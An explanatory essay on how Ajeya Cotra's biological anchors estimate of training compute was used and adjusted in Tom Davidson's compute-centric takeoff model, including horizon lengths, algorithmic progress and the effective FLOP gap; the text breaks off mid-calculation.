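# How AI takeoff and growth models reused the biological anchors estimate of training compute

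## The biological anchors estimate of training compute

The biological anchors report, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), forecasts when transformative AI (TAI) might arrive. Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and circulated it as a draft. She estimated how much computation was involved in things biology has already produced, such as an adult human brain or the whole history of animal evolution. She then used these estimates to produce a probability distribution over the amount of computation a developer would need to train a transformative system.

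Researchers who model AI takeoff (how fast AI goes from doing some human work to doing all of it) and its effect on economic growth need a threshold of training compute at which full automation becomes possible. Several took theirs from Cotra, either as a whole distribution or as a single number.

Transformative AI means AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra quantified this as a roughly tenfold increase in the growth rate of the world economy, from about 3% a year to about 30%. A system with that effect could be a close substitute for almost any human worker, or an automated scientist that speeds up research enough to bring other transformative technologies within a few years. Later models often use artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the target instead, meaning AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks. In his takeoff report for Open Philanthropy,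 Tom Davidson treats Cotra's framework as usable for either target.

### Counting computation

The unit of training compute is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. Training runs use so many that people write the totals as powers of ten. In 2019 the company DeepMind used about 1e23 FLOP (a 1 followed by 23 zeros) to train AlphaStar, a system that plays the video game StarCraft, at a cost of around $1 million. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 1e27 FLOP is 10,000 times AlphaStar's training compute, or four orders of magnitude more.

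To train a model, a computer runs it on many examples and repeatedly adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine what it does. Anyone with the finished parameters can then run the model with a tiny fraction of the computation that training took. Cotra measured the computation needed to run a model in FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the amount of reading, thinking or acting that would take a person one second, however fast the hardware does it.

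### Three factors and one date

Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, describes the framework in its visual guide *Grokking bioanchors* as treating compute as a key bottleneck to progress. Cotra split the timing question into three estimates.

She began with the training requirement, R, the number of FLOP that would have been enough to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. R is counterfactual because it assumes that the experts of 2020 were given an enormous amount of computing power and two to five years to experiment and design a training run.

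The compute that some developer could afford in a given year, C(t), depends on the price of computation and on willingness to spend. Cotra expected the price to halve about every two and a half years. She tentatively assumed a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending then rising towards a ceiling of about 1% of the largest country's annual output.

The remaining factor, A(t), is algorithmic progress, measured as how many times more efficient algorithms are in year t than in 2020. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown found that the computation needed for one image-recognition task halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. Cotra assumed a longer halving time, closer to two and a half years. Her reasons, quoted in a reader's comment on her *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), were that researchers could optimise directly for narrow benchmarks like that one, whereas nobody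 could yet measure progress on a transformative task, which might also require advances on several separate problems.

A transformative training run becomes affordable in the first year in which

C(t) ≥ R / A(t), or equivalently C(t) × A(t) ≥ R.

The left side of the second form is effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms relative to a base year. A run of 1e30 physical FLOP, in a year when algorithms are a hundred times as efficient as in 2020, counts as 1e32 effective FLOP in 2020 terms (a later base year would give a smaller number). Cotra instead kept compute in physical units and lowered the requirement over time. The two methods agree only if the same A(t) applies to every value of R. Cotra assumed less room for improvement under the anchors that require less compute, so applying a single efficiency figure to all of them slightly simplifies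 her model.

### The neural network anchors and horizon length

Three of the six anchors start from the brain as a running machine. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 1e15 FLOP per second. She added an order of magnitude because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat worse than nature's, which gave 1e16 FLOP per subjective second for a transformative model. Existing networks do a fairly steady amount of arithmetic per parameter, and from that ratio she got about 3e14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. Training compute then follows from

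Training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α

where F is FLOP per subjective second, H is the horizon length in subjective seconds, P is the number of parameters, and K·P^α is the number of data points that a model of that size needs. Experiments on language models suggested an exponent α of about 0.8. In 2022 new experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues put it at 1 instead, as Cotra acknowledged in *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*.

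Horizon length was her largest source of uncertainty. It is the amount of subjective time a model has to act before anyone can tell whether a small change has made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets an answer almost at once, so its horizon is about a second. If the only test of a model is whether it masters an unfamiliar profession, each data point might take months. H enters the formula as a plain multiplier, so a horizon a thousand times longer means a thousand times the training compute. Cotra considered everything from one second to 32 years plausible and cut the range into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale:

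- short, from 1 second to about 17 minutes (median 32 seconds)
- medium, from 17 minutes to about 1.7 weeks (median 8.8 hours)
- long, from 1.7 weeks to 32 years (median about one year)

Cotra's argument for long horizons is based on how efficiently models learn. Standard training methods use data very inefficiently. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on about as much text as a person could read in 3,000 years, yet it was less useful than a person in nearly every language-based job. A transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, so training a model to have it may require feedback on a similar timescale. Cotra thought cost could explain why models in 2020 showed little of this kind of learning. By her formula, training a model between a bee and a mouse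 in size to learn new video games as fast as a human would take about 2e25 FLOP, or $200 million, and nobody had a reason to spend that much.

There were also reasons to expect shorter horizons. Human overseers can reward a step that looks likely to help later without waiting to see whether it does. Long chains of reasoning break down into short steps that a model can learn separately. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 was trained with a horizon of about two minutes and beat strong players, although a match lasts around twenty minutes.

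If a task mixes horizons, its effective (average) horizon depends heavily on the mixture. In one simple scheme, a fraction q of the data goes to the shortest skills, the same fraction of what is left goes to the next shortest, and so on. Lowering q from 0.8 to 0.2 lengthens the effective horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, which raises training compute by about five orders of magnitude. Cotra left readers to set q in a spreadsheet.

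### A lifetime, a genome and evolution

The lifetime anchor is the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. At 1e15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds (about 32 years), this comes to 1e24 FLOP. Cotra raised this by a factor of 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, partly because machine learning systems already needed far more data than a human sees in a lifetime.

For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized estimate of the compute needed to run the model but replaced the 3e14 parameters with 7.5e8, the number of bytes in the human genome, and assumed horizons of one to 32 years. The rationale is that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than all possible brains. She was sceptical because, if so few parameters were enough, training the video-game learner would have cost only a little over $2 million, and somebody would probably have built one.

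The evolution anchor covers the computation in all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Cotra multiplied about 1e16 seconds of evolution by 1e21 creatures alive at any one time, each computing about as much as a nematode worm (1e4 FLOP per second), to get 1e41 FLOP. She said she had spent the least time on this anchor.

Before combining the six distributions, Cotra reduced the probability they gave to low amounts of compute. Some of them, especially the lifetime anchor, gave substantial probability to amounts that companies could already buy in 2020. She argued that if 1e24 FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model, or at least one with massive economic impact. So she set the probability below 1e23 FLOP to zero and scaled it down between 1e23 and 1e27 FLOP, with smaller reductions at higher amounts. This removed about 30% of the lifetime distribution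 and 10% of the short-horizon one, barely changed the others, and moved the lifetime median from 1e27 to 1e28 FLOP.

| Anchor | Central estimate (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 1e28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 1e31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3e33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3e34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 1e38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 1e41 | 10% |
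| More than evolution | no value given | 10% |

### The weights and the combined distribution

Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor best describes the training run that would work with the least compute. She regarded the long-horizon network as a cautious default, and thought there was an 80% chance that it or something requiring less compute would be enough. She gave the medium horizon the largest share of that 80% because she found it easier to believe that clever methods would shorten the horizon by two or three orders of magnitude than by five or six.

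The last row of the table covers the possibility that even rerunning evolution's computation would fail with 2020 methods. Cotra gave this only 10% because machine learning had already reproduced some evolved abilities, such as recognising objects, with a minute fraction of the computation evolution used. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than one second of evolutionary history. Evolution also looks wasteful as a search method, because its populations were far larger than the search required and its signal of which animals were fitter was noisy. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see a case for 50%.

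Cotra charts the combined distribution without stating its median, but the weights can be used to estimate it roughly. The anchors below the medium-horizon network have a combined weight of 35%, as does everything above it, so the median is near that anchor's central estimate of 3e34 FLOP. Because the individual distributions are wide and overlap, the actual median could differ by about an order of magnitude. The spread matters more than the median, since the central estimates alone span 13 orders of magnitude and a tenth of the probability lies above the largest of them.

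Combining this distribution with projections of affordable compute and algorithmic progress gives a median year of 2052. In a comparison of published forecasts, Epoch AI reports that the same model gives a 10% chance by 2031 and does not reach 90% until after 2100. In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040.

The estimate uses some measured inputs, such as the size of the genome and the data that particular models consumed, but the weights are one researcher's opinion. She acknowledged that a reasonable person could choose quite different weights, and she could see how someone might put the 80% "closer to ⅓". That change alone would raise the median from around 3e34 FLOP to more than 1e38, past the long-horizon anchor.

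The distribution, however, can easily be used without the rest of the work. It contains no assumption about chip prices, budgets or the future pace of algorithmic research, so a modeller can keep R and supply a different C(t) and A(t). Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* judges a timeline centred on the 2050s no longer plausible, but credits Cotra with foreseeing the AI boom. A forecast date can be wrong because spending grew or algorithms improved faster than she assumed, so a wrong date does not establish whether R was also wrong.

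The last 10% of the probability is the only part of the distribution that is hard to separate from Cotra's timeline. She drew it in her chart as a dummy curve whose location she called irrelevant, and in her timeline it meant no transformative AI this century. Anyone who wants to use random thresholds from the distribution in a simulation has to decide where to put that 10%, or leave it out.

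## What Davidson's takeoff model inherited and what it changed

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how many years AI would take to go from being able to do a fifth of the cognitive work in the economy to being able to do all of it. To answer this question, which Cotra had not asked, he used the Full Takeoff Model, a simulation of AI spending, computer chips, algorithms and world output that Epoch AI coded. The simulation needs a level of effective compute at which AI can do everything, which Davidson took from the biological anchors report.

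### The inherited assumptions

Davidson's model mainly inherited Cotra's probability distribution over training requirements. He sampled training requirements from that distribution, but for his other inputs he chose a conservative, a best-guess and an aggressive value and sampled between them. He also kept Cotra's reduction in the probability of low requirements, which she had made because transformative AI did not seem close. When a set of sampled inputs implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, he redrew the other inputs but kept the training requirement, because reducing the probability of low requirements again would have counted the same evidence twice.

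The distribution makes sense only if some amount of compute would have been enough to train the target system with the algorithms of 2020. Davidson accepts this premise, including Cotra's allowance of two to five years for experts to experiment. Under this premise, the only effect of better algorithms is to reduce the FLOP needed.

Davidson also followed Cotra in making a cautious assumption about algorithmic progress. According to the full *Takeoff speeds report*, her best-guess spreadsheet assumes that efficiency doubles every two years under the medium- and long-horizon anchors and every three years under the short-horizon one. Davidson uses 2.5 years throughout. Most measurements in particular domains show a doubling every one to two years, and his companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, cites an Epoch estimate of ten months for image recognition.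 He calls his 2.5-year figure conservative and estimates that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years. He is inconsistent, though, since he describes software as already doubling roughly once a year when he argues that superintelligence would follow AGI within a year.

Cotra assumed that algorithms would eventually reach a maximum efficiency, and Davidson's model also has a ceiling, with research yielding less as algorithms approach it. Davidson bases the size of this ceiling on the human brain. Cotra estimated that a person's brain performs about 1e24 FLOP in its first 30 years, which is 12 orders of magnitude below Davidson's best guess of 1e36 FLOP for training AGI with 2020 algorithms. Algorithms that learned as efficiently as a brain would therefore be a trillion times better than those of 2020. Cotra's lifetime anchor uses the same 1e24 figure as a starting point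 for estimating the training requirement, while Davidson's model uses it to limit how far better algorithms can reduce that requirement.

### A harder target

Davidson defines AGI as AI that can readily perform roughly all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the human brain does. For a plumber, this includes diagnosing a problem and deciding how to fix it, but not the physical labour. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority.

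Transformative AI might fall short of AGI. For example, an automated scientist could speed up economic growth tenfold without being able to do every other professional's thinking. To keep the explanation simple, Davidson's full report at first treats Cotra's forecast as a forecast of AGI, and adjusts for the difference later. He gives Cotra's median for transformative AI as 1e35 FLOP, a little above the roughly 3e34 that her weights suggest. He then multiplies this by ten because AGI is harder, which gives 1e36 FLOP.

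Davidson does not derive the factor of ten from the anchors. The factor is small compared with the spread of the anchors, but it still shifts the forecast by years. In Davidson's summary of Cotra's trends, effective compute in the largest training run grows by 0.36 orders of magnitude a year at first and 0.26 later, so making the requirement ten times higher delays reaching it by about three or four years.

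There is also an argument for a lower number. Cotra estimated the compute needed to train one unified system, whereas Davidson's AGI could be many narrower systems working together, and he thinks his model fits that interpretation better. If developers could cover all cognitive tasks with several systems that each took less compute to train, no single training run would need as much as the unified system. Davidson acknowledges this possibility in the full report but does not lower his estimate to account for it.

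### Whether it is the same distribution

In his summary, Davidson puts his median year for AGI at 2043, ten years earlier than Cotra's model gives for transformative AI, "despite using the same distribution over AGI training requirements". According to a note in the version published by Open Philanthropy, he adjusted that distribution by raising the requirements by one order of magnitude and reducing the probability of needing more compute than evolution from 10% to 4%.

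The increase is consistent with calling the distribution the same. If AGI takes ten times as much compute as transformative AI under every anchor, every value rises by one order of magnitude and the shape does not change. For example, the medium-horizon anchor's central estimate rises from 3e34 to 3e35 FLOP, and the evolution anchor's from 1e41 to 1e42. As the full report explains, Davidson converted Cotra's estimate to a different target without changing her view of which anchor is most likely.

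The note cuts the probability that evolution's compute is not enough from 10% to 4% without giving a reason. The change of target does not explain the cut, because a harder target would, if anything, make that outcome more likely. The cut has little effect on the median. If Davidson shared the six percentage points among the other anchors in proportion to their weights, each weight rose by about 7%, and the new median is at what had been the 47th percentile. The tail changes more, because Cotra treated the 10% as meaning no transformative AI this century, and the cut removes more than half of the probability she had reserved for that case.

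The distribution therefore has the same anchors and relative weights, but a higher target and a thinner tail. In a comparison that uses single values instead of distributions, Davidson has Cotra's model reaching transformative AI in 2050 with a requirement of 1e35 FLOP, and his own model reaching AI that can automate all cognitive work in 2044 with a requirement of 1e36 FLOP. The higher requirement would by itself make the date later, so the earlier date must come from the rest of the model.

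### The best guess of 1e36 FLOP

For the headline run, Davidson replaces the distribution with his median, 1e36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. In this run, AI can perform all cognitive tasks once the largest training run reaches 1e36 effective FLOP. It can perform 20% of them at 1e32, a threshold that comes from a separate estimate of the effective FLOP gap. Davidson uses single values like these in the full report to simplify the explanation, and returns to the distribution when he runs the simulation thousands of times with sampled inputs.

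The largest published training run that Davidson knew of in July 2022, for Google's language model PaLM, took about 3e24 FLOP. His best guess was more than 11 orders of magnitude higher. He describes this guess as high compared with some other people's estimates, and he also ran his takeoff model with a distribution whose median is about 1e31 FLOP. Anyone can enter a different value in the online version.

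The figure of 1e36 also depends on the finished system running with an ordinary amount of compute. Davidson's best guess for running an AGI is 1e16 FLOP per second with 2020 algorithms, which matches Cotra's estimate for a transformative model. Combined with the training figure and some other assumptions, this implies that by the time anyone could train an AGI, there would be enough compute to run about 10 trillion copies. Developers could use some of that compute to run a less capable model for longer on each problem. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a maths problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger.

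Davidson thinks this trade could reduce the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, possibly more. Including it in the model brings his best-guess date forward by about five years. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected to leaving the option off by default, arguing that there was a very strong case that developers would make this trade. With the option on, a training run below 1e36 can be enough for full automation if there is plenty of compute left to run the model.

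### Modelled trends in place of fixed ones

Cotra projected spending, hardware and algorithms forward at steady rates up to a limit. Davidson made them depend on how much people invest. He used semi-endogenous growth models, in which research produces progress but each further gain takes more research than the last.

| Input | Cotra's projection | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest training run | Doubles every 2.5 years until it reaches 1% of US output, then grows 3% a year | The run's share of the world's chips triples each year up to a cap, while world spending on chips doubles about every 3 years |
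| Hardware (FLOP per dollar) | Doubles every 2.5 years up to a maximum | Doubles about 5 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending |
| Algorithms | Efficiency doubles every 2 to 3 years up to a maximum | Efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of cumulative research spending |

The faster growth in spending starts at what Davidson calls "wake up", when governments, technology companies and other important actors recognise how valuable advanced AI could be. He bases his growth rates for this period on loose comparisons, such as wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build a chip factory. He calls these rates "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

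The hardware figure is based on more data. Between 2006 and 2022, cumulative spending on semiconductor research grew by about 5.4% a year, while the computation a dollar could buy (FLOP per dollar) on graphics processors, the chips most used for AI, grew by about 28% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives 5.2 doublings of FLOP per dollar for each doubling of cumulative spending. The result depends on the period and the data. Davidson gets 7.1 for 1970 to 2008 and 4.3 for 2008 to 2018.

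At first, this makes hardware progress slower than Cotra assumed, with FLOP per dollar doubling about every three years. Davidson expects annual research spending to grow by about 17% a year after wake-up, and if cumulative spending grew at that rate, FLOP per dollar would double about every nine months. But the cumulative total includes decades of earlier research, so its growth takes more than ten years to catch up with the new rate.

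The inherited 2.5-year doubling time for algorithms is no longer a fixed trend in Davidson's model, but it still affects the model. Davidson used it, along with what he calls a shaky estimate of how fast research spending had grown, to calculate the figure of 1.25 for how strongly algorithms respond to investment. Using the 16-month doubling time that OpenAI measured for image recognition would have made that figure nearly twice as high. Cotra's caution about past progress therefore also lowers the model's estimate of how much future investment will improve algorithms.

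The companion post lists the switch to modelled trends as one of two major changes to Cotra's framework. The other is that AI systems short of AGI take over part of the research and production, which speeds up all three inputs.

### What the fixed requirement leaves out

Davidson still assumes that better algorithms only lower a fixed training requirement. On this premise, developers can reach AGI by improving and scaling up current machine learning approaches, without discovering a new paradigm. If AGI depends on an idea that no amount of 2020-style training could replace, the training requirement has no finite value and the distribution cannot be used to predict when AGI will arrive. The companion post describes Cotra's framework as allowing some probability that "no amount would be enough". The closest thing to this in her distribution is the chance that AGI needs more compute than evolution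 used. Davidson cut that chance to 4%, which is a small allowance for the premise being wrong, given that the other 96% depends on it.

The reviewer objected to the premise for the opposite reason, arguing that new methods could make AGI arrive much sooner. One example was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The reviewer considered this a qualitative advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency do not capture, and would not have been shocked if another such trick led to AGI within a few years. The reviewer also distrusted the brain comparisons behind the anchors, and thought artificial networks might match the brain with 1% as many synapses.

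A more technical objection concerns the multiplication of compute by algorithmic efficiency. If a better algorithm is worth ten times as much compute, Davidson's formula makes it worth ten times as much in a training run of any size. The reviewer cited experiments by Droppo and Elibol (2021) on two network designs, the older LSTM and the transformer, which modern language models use. The transformer's errors fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale. The two designs performed equally well at C₀ = 3.5e18 FLOP, and to match a transformer at larger scales an LSTM needed

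C(LSTM) / C₀ = (C(transformer) / C₀)^1.18.

By this formula, the transformer's advantage is about tenfold at 1e24 FLOP and about 1,400-fold at 1e36. Measuring the advantage at the scale of 2022 training runs and applying the result to AGI would underestimate it by a factor of roughly 150. The reviewer calculated that three such advances before AGI could raise the underestimate to a factor of several million, or about half the orders of magnitude between 1e24 and 1e36 FLOP. That figure is speculative, because it extends one comparison between two designs far beyond the sizes at which anyone had tested them. But the objection requires only that an algorithm's advantage can depend on scale. If it does, no single efficiency figure will correctly convert physical compute into effective compute for both 2022 training runs and an AGI.

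Davidson's model also leaves out the work of collecting data and building training environments, the simulated settings in which a system can practise. Cotra's formula has the same gap, since it counts only the compute needed to process each data point. Davidson acknowledges the omission and suggests that a fuller model might let developers make progress through either more compute or better data. Growing investment and automation would also help with data, but he notes that the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years, as some other inputs were. Takeoff could therefore be slower or faster, depending on how quickly developers could get more good data.

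Davidson doubts that AI progress will jump suddenly, mainly because he finds the specific arguments for such jumps unconvincing. He gives about a 6% chance of a substantial discontinuity around the human range of ability, meaning more than ten years of progress at the previous rate in one step. He then adjusts the model's results by judgement, adding about ten percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because of such jumps. He also lengthens takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in using AI and for work the model omits, such as gathering data. He lists the need for new paradigms among the best arguments for a slow takeoff, but does not give it a separate number. These adjustments change the length of takeoff but leave the training requirement at 1e36 FLOP.

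## The effective FLOP gap between partial and full automation

A takeoff model also has to say what AI can do below the threshold for full automation. Davidson therefore adds a second threshold, the compute needed to train AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks. He calls the ratio between the two the effective FLOP gap:

Effective FLOP gap = R(100%) / R(20%)

His best guesses are 1e36 effective FLOP for full automation and 1e32 for partial automation, a gap of a factor of 10,000, or four orders of magnitude. The largest training run has to grow by that much during takeoff, so dividing the gap by the number of orders of magnitude the run grows each year gives a rough length for takeoff. At half an order of magnitude a year, takeoff would last eight years.

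### What the 20% refers to

Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020, calculated as the time they spent on it multiplied by their hourly pay. The weights stay at their 2020 values because automation changes a task's share of the economy. Farming's share, for example, shrank as machines made food cheaper.

The roboticist Hans Moravec pictured AI's abilities as water rising over a landscape of human skills. In Davidson's version, each piece of land is a task, its area is the task's economic value, and its height is the training compute AI needs to perform the task. The effective FLOP gap is how far the water has to rise between covering a fifth of the land and covering all of it.

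Davidson describes the choice of 20% as fairly arbitrary. AI might automate 5% of tasks through a single success such as driving, and by 50% it might already be close to transforming the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and about half of it went to workers, so a fifth of their work was worth roughly $10 trillion. When he was writing, estimates of the AI market ranged from $10 billion to $100 billion, which suggested that AI could readily automate less than 1% of tasks.

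The gap is defined by the tasks AI can readily perform, whereas Davidson measures takeoff speed by the tasks AI could readily automate. Automating a task also requires enough compute to run AI copies for all the work people do on it. If people write a billion emails a day, an AI that writes good emails can perform the task, but it can automate the task only once there is enough compute for its copies to write more than a billion a day. In Davidson's simulations, this compute requirement rarely causes a delay, though it matters more if AGI needs little training compute. Neither measure requires anyone to have adopted the AI.

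The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that a fixed scale of tasks has some weaknesses. The economy creates new tasks, and automating one task can make the next easier to automate by standardising the work around it. The compute needed for later tasks would then fall over time, but in the model it stays fixed. Davidson thinks correcting this would make both very fast and very slow takeoffs less likely.

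### Limits on the size of the gap

Davidson thought the AI systems of 2022 were nowhere near able to do a fifth of cognitive work. If AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, the gap must be smaller than the distance from PaLM's 3e24 FLOP, which is about 11.5 orders of magnitude. (His summary prints this limit as 7.5, apparently by mistake, since the full report gives 12.) He judged that even a training run 300 times larger, at about 1e27 effective FLOP, would not be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine orders of magnitude.

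The *Takeoff speeds report* supports this judgement with a rough extrapolation. The economic value of AI seemed to be doubling about every two years, while the compute used in the largest training run grew about tenfold over the same period. Even if the systems of 2022 could do 1% of tasks, reaching 20% would take more than four doublings, and therefore more than four orders of magnitude more compute. That puts the 20% threshold above 3e28 FLOP. Davidson concludes that the threshold is above 1e27 FLOP and probably above 1e28. If full automation requires 1e36 FLOP, a threshold above 1e28 means a gap of at most eight orders of magnitude, which is the top of his range.

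Both figures depend on his impression of what AI could do in 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, written the following year, raised the possibility that AI could already do 20% of jobs. If AI reached 20% at, say, 1e26 effective FLOP, either the gap is ten orders of magnitude or AGI needs much less than 1e36. The performance of existing systems therefore constrains the two numbers jointly but doesn't determine either one.

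### Evidence from AI systems

The most direct evidence on the size of the gap is how much more compute some tasks need than others. The *Takeoff speeds report* uses Lukas Finnveden's extrapolation of how OpenAI's GPT models would improve on a set of language benchmarks. In the extrapolation, the models would pass 90% on the first benchmark with four or five orders of magnitude less training compute than on the last. Davidson reduces this gap to three orders of magnitude because newer ways of dividing compute between model size and data use each FLOP more efficiently. He then adds two because jobs vary more than benchmarks do.

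The method of training can widen the gap further. AlphaStar, which learned largely by playing, took about four orders of magnitude more compute to train than GPT-1, an early OpenAI language model with a similar number of parameters. If some jobs require AlphaStar's kind of training and others only GPT-1's, this difference could add to the variation among language tasks. Davidson's best guess from this evidence is a gap of five orders of magnitude, and he considers eight plausible.

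Horizon length could explain part of the variation. If a ten-second horizon is enough for 20% of tasks but AGI requires a one-month horizon, the gap in training compute is more than five orders of magnitude. With horizons of one second and one year, it would be about 7.5. Davidson gives this argument little weight because he considers the concept's usefulness debatable and does not know whether the two systems' horizons would differ much.

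He also considers how quickly AI improves within a single domain. GPT-3's training run used about 300 times as much effective FLOP as GPT-2's, counting both extra compute and better algorithms. He guesses that AI able to do 20% of language tasks would need two more improvements of that size to do all of them, which makes the gap about five orders of magnitude, or four with newer training methods. The game of Go suggests a smaller gap. About 2,800 Elo points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world, and each doubling of AlphaGo's training compute added 300 to 700 points. Crossing that range therefore took four to nine doublings, or one to three orders of magnitude.

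The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* considers this kind of evidence a category error. AI overtook every human at Go while still unable to do most jobs, so the compute needed to cross the human range in one game is weak evidence of how much more compute it takes to automate hard jobs than easy ones. The objection is weaker for the GPT comparison, since language tasks make up much of cognitive work. But Davidson's figure for that comparison comes from an impression of how much GPT-3 improved on GPT-2 and a guess about how many more such steps are needed.

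### Evidence from brains and jobs

Brain comparisons suggest a smaller gap. The *Takeoff speeds report* concludes from studies of brain volume and IQ that a 10% larger brain adds about 4.5 IQ points. Making a brain ten times larger takes 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points. Davidson thinks raising IQ from 45 to 155 would be enough to go from performing less than 20% of tasks to performing nearly all of them. If a model ten times larger needs a hundred times the training compute, the gap is two orders of magnitude.

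This extrapolation goes far beyond the range of human brain sizes and depends on larger brains causing higher IQ. The correlation between brain size and IQ in the largest study, of 13,608 people, was only 0.25. The hundredfold figure is also doubtful because it depends on larger brains learning from proportionally more data, and people with larger brains do not get more years of experience. Without that assumption, the gap is only one order of magnitude. Comparing humans with chimpanzees gives a gap of one or two orders of magnitude, and comparing humans with rats gives four to six.

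A more basic problem is that AI's strengths differ from people's. For example, a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which someone with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. Tasks vary both in how much intelligence they demand from people and in how hard they are for machines compared with people, and IQ comparisons cover only the first. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* therefore accepts the brain evidence only as a loose lower bound.

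Davidson's other argument for a small gap is that organisations may get little use from AI until it can do most of a job. For example, an AI that can write a presentation from a detailed plan may be of little use if preparing the plan in the right format takes as long as writing the presentation. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives a toy example with 100 basic tasks, in which every job uses 90 of them and an employer cannot use AI in a job until it can do 80 of the 90. AI then contributes almost nothing until it is close to doing whole jobs, and most jobs come within its abilities at about the same time. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" strengthens this effect, because AI has to be more capable before it reaches the 20% mark.

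### Whether the evidence supports four

Davidson scores each piece of evidence from 1 to 5 for how much weight he gives it.

| Evidence | Gap it suggests (orders of magnitude) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AGI training requirement | Upper limit | 5 |
| Limits of 2022 systems | Below about 9 | 3 |
| Horizon length | More than 5 | 2 |
| Differences between domains | About 5, possibly 8 | 4 |
| Improvement within a domain | About 5 | 3 |
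| Brain size across species | About 3 | 2 |
| Brain size among humans | 2 to 3 | 3 |
| Difficulty of partial automation | Smaller, no figure | 4 |

He gives no formula for combining them. A weighted average of the five rows with central estimates (counting horizon length as 5) is about 4.2, and the difficulty of partial automation would reduce it a little. The best guess of four is therefore consistent with his weights.

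The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects to averaging these figures because several are lower bounds. If one argument shows that the gap is at least two and another that it is at least five, then the gap is at least five. On this view, Davidson may be underestimating the gap. However, the reviewer describes the gap as running from the easiest economically useful task to the hardest. Davidson starts counting only after AI can do the easiest fifth, so his gap should be smaller. The benchmark comparison has the same problem because it runs from the first benchmark to the last.

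Davidson's best guess of four orders of magnitude is a reasonable compromise between arguments for five or more and arguments for one or two. But nobody had measured how the share of paid work that AI can do rises with training compute, so his range of one to eight reflects the evidence better than his best guess does. A gap near one is plausible only if partial automation is very difficult, because otherwise AI's uneven abilities should let it do many jobs long before it can do all of them.

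### How the training requirement constrains the gap

Davidson starts from a best guess of four orders of magnitude and adjusts it for the training requirement. If AGI needs only 1e30 FLOP, the *Takeoff speeds report* lowers the guess to two or three, because the 20% threshold is above 1e27 and so less than three orders of magnitude away. If AGI needs 1e38 FLOP or more, the report raises it to five or six. A requirement that high suggests that AGI needs training on long horizons, while AI trained on short horizons could still do a lot of valuable work. An error in the training requirement taken from Cotra would therefore also affect the estimated gap.

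The model adds a further constraint through the tasks below 20%. It calculates the whole curve from the training requirement and the gap, and makes the distance from about 1% of tasks to 20% half as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. With a requirement R and a gap of G orders of magnitude, the threshold for about 1% is R divided by 10^(1.5G). For the best guesses this comes to 1e30 FLOP. If the systems of 2022 could do no more than 1% of tasks, the threshold cannot be much below 3e24, which means that

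1.5 × G ≤ log₁₀(R / 3e24).

The largest possible gap is then about 7.7 orders of magnitude for a requirement of 1e36, but only 3.7 for 1e30.

Davidson believes the distance from 1% to 20% is at least as long as the distance from 20% to 100%. He did not build this into the model because it would rule out too many combinations of inputs. For example, with a requirement of 1e30 FLOP and a gap of four orders of magnitude, the threshold for 1% would be 1e22 FLOP, about a 300th of the largest training run of 2022. AI should then already have been able to add far more than $500 billion a year to the economy, which did not fit its observed revenues. He acknowledges that this is a reason to expect the true gap to be smaller than the largest one his model allows. When he samples the inputs at random, rejecting combinations that imply too much automation already lowers the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders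 of magnitude.

### Why a wider gap means slower takeoff but earlier AGI

If the training requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP, widening the gap from two to six orders of magnitude lowers the 20% threshold from 1e34 to 1e30. Takeoff lasts longer because effective compute must grow more to get from 20% to 100%. But AGI arrives sooner, because AI starts doing a substantial share of the work much earlier, which speeds up research and increases the output that pays for larger training runs.

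A simplified calculation shows the effect. Let D be the number of orders of magnitude between the largest training run today and AGI. The largest run grows by s orders of magnitude a year until AI can do 20% of tasks, and by a faster rate f after that. Then

Length of takeoff = G / f

Years until AGI = (D − G) / s + G / f

Each order of magnitude added to the gap lengthens takeoff by 1/f years. It also replaces an order of magnitude at the slow rate with one at the fast rate, which brings AGI forward by 1/s − 1/f years. With D = 12, s = 0.5 and f = 1, chosen only for illustration, the results are:
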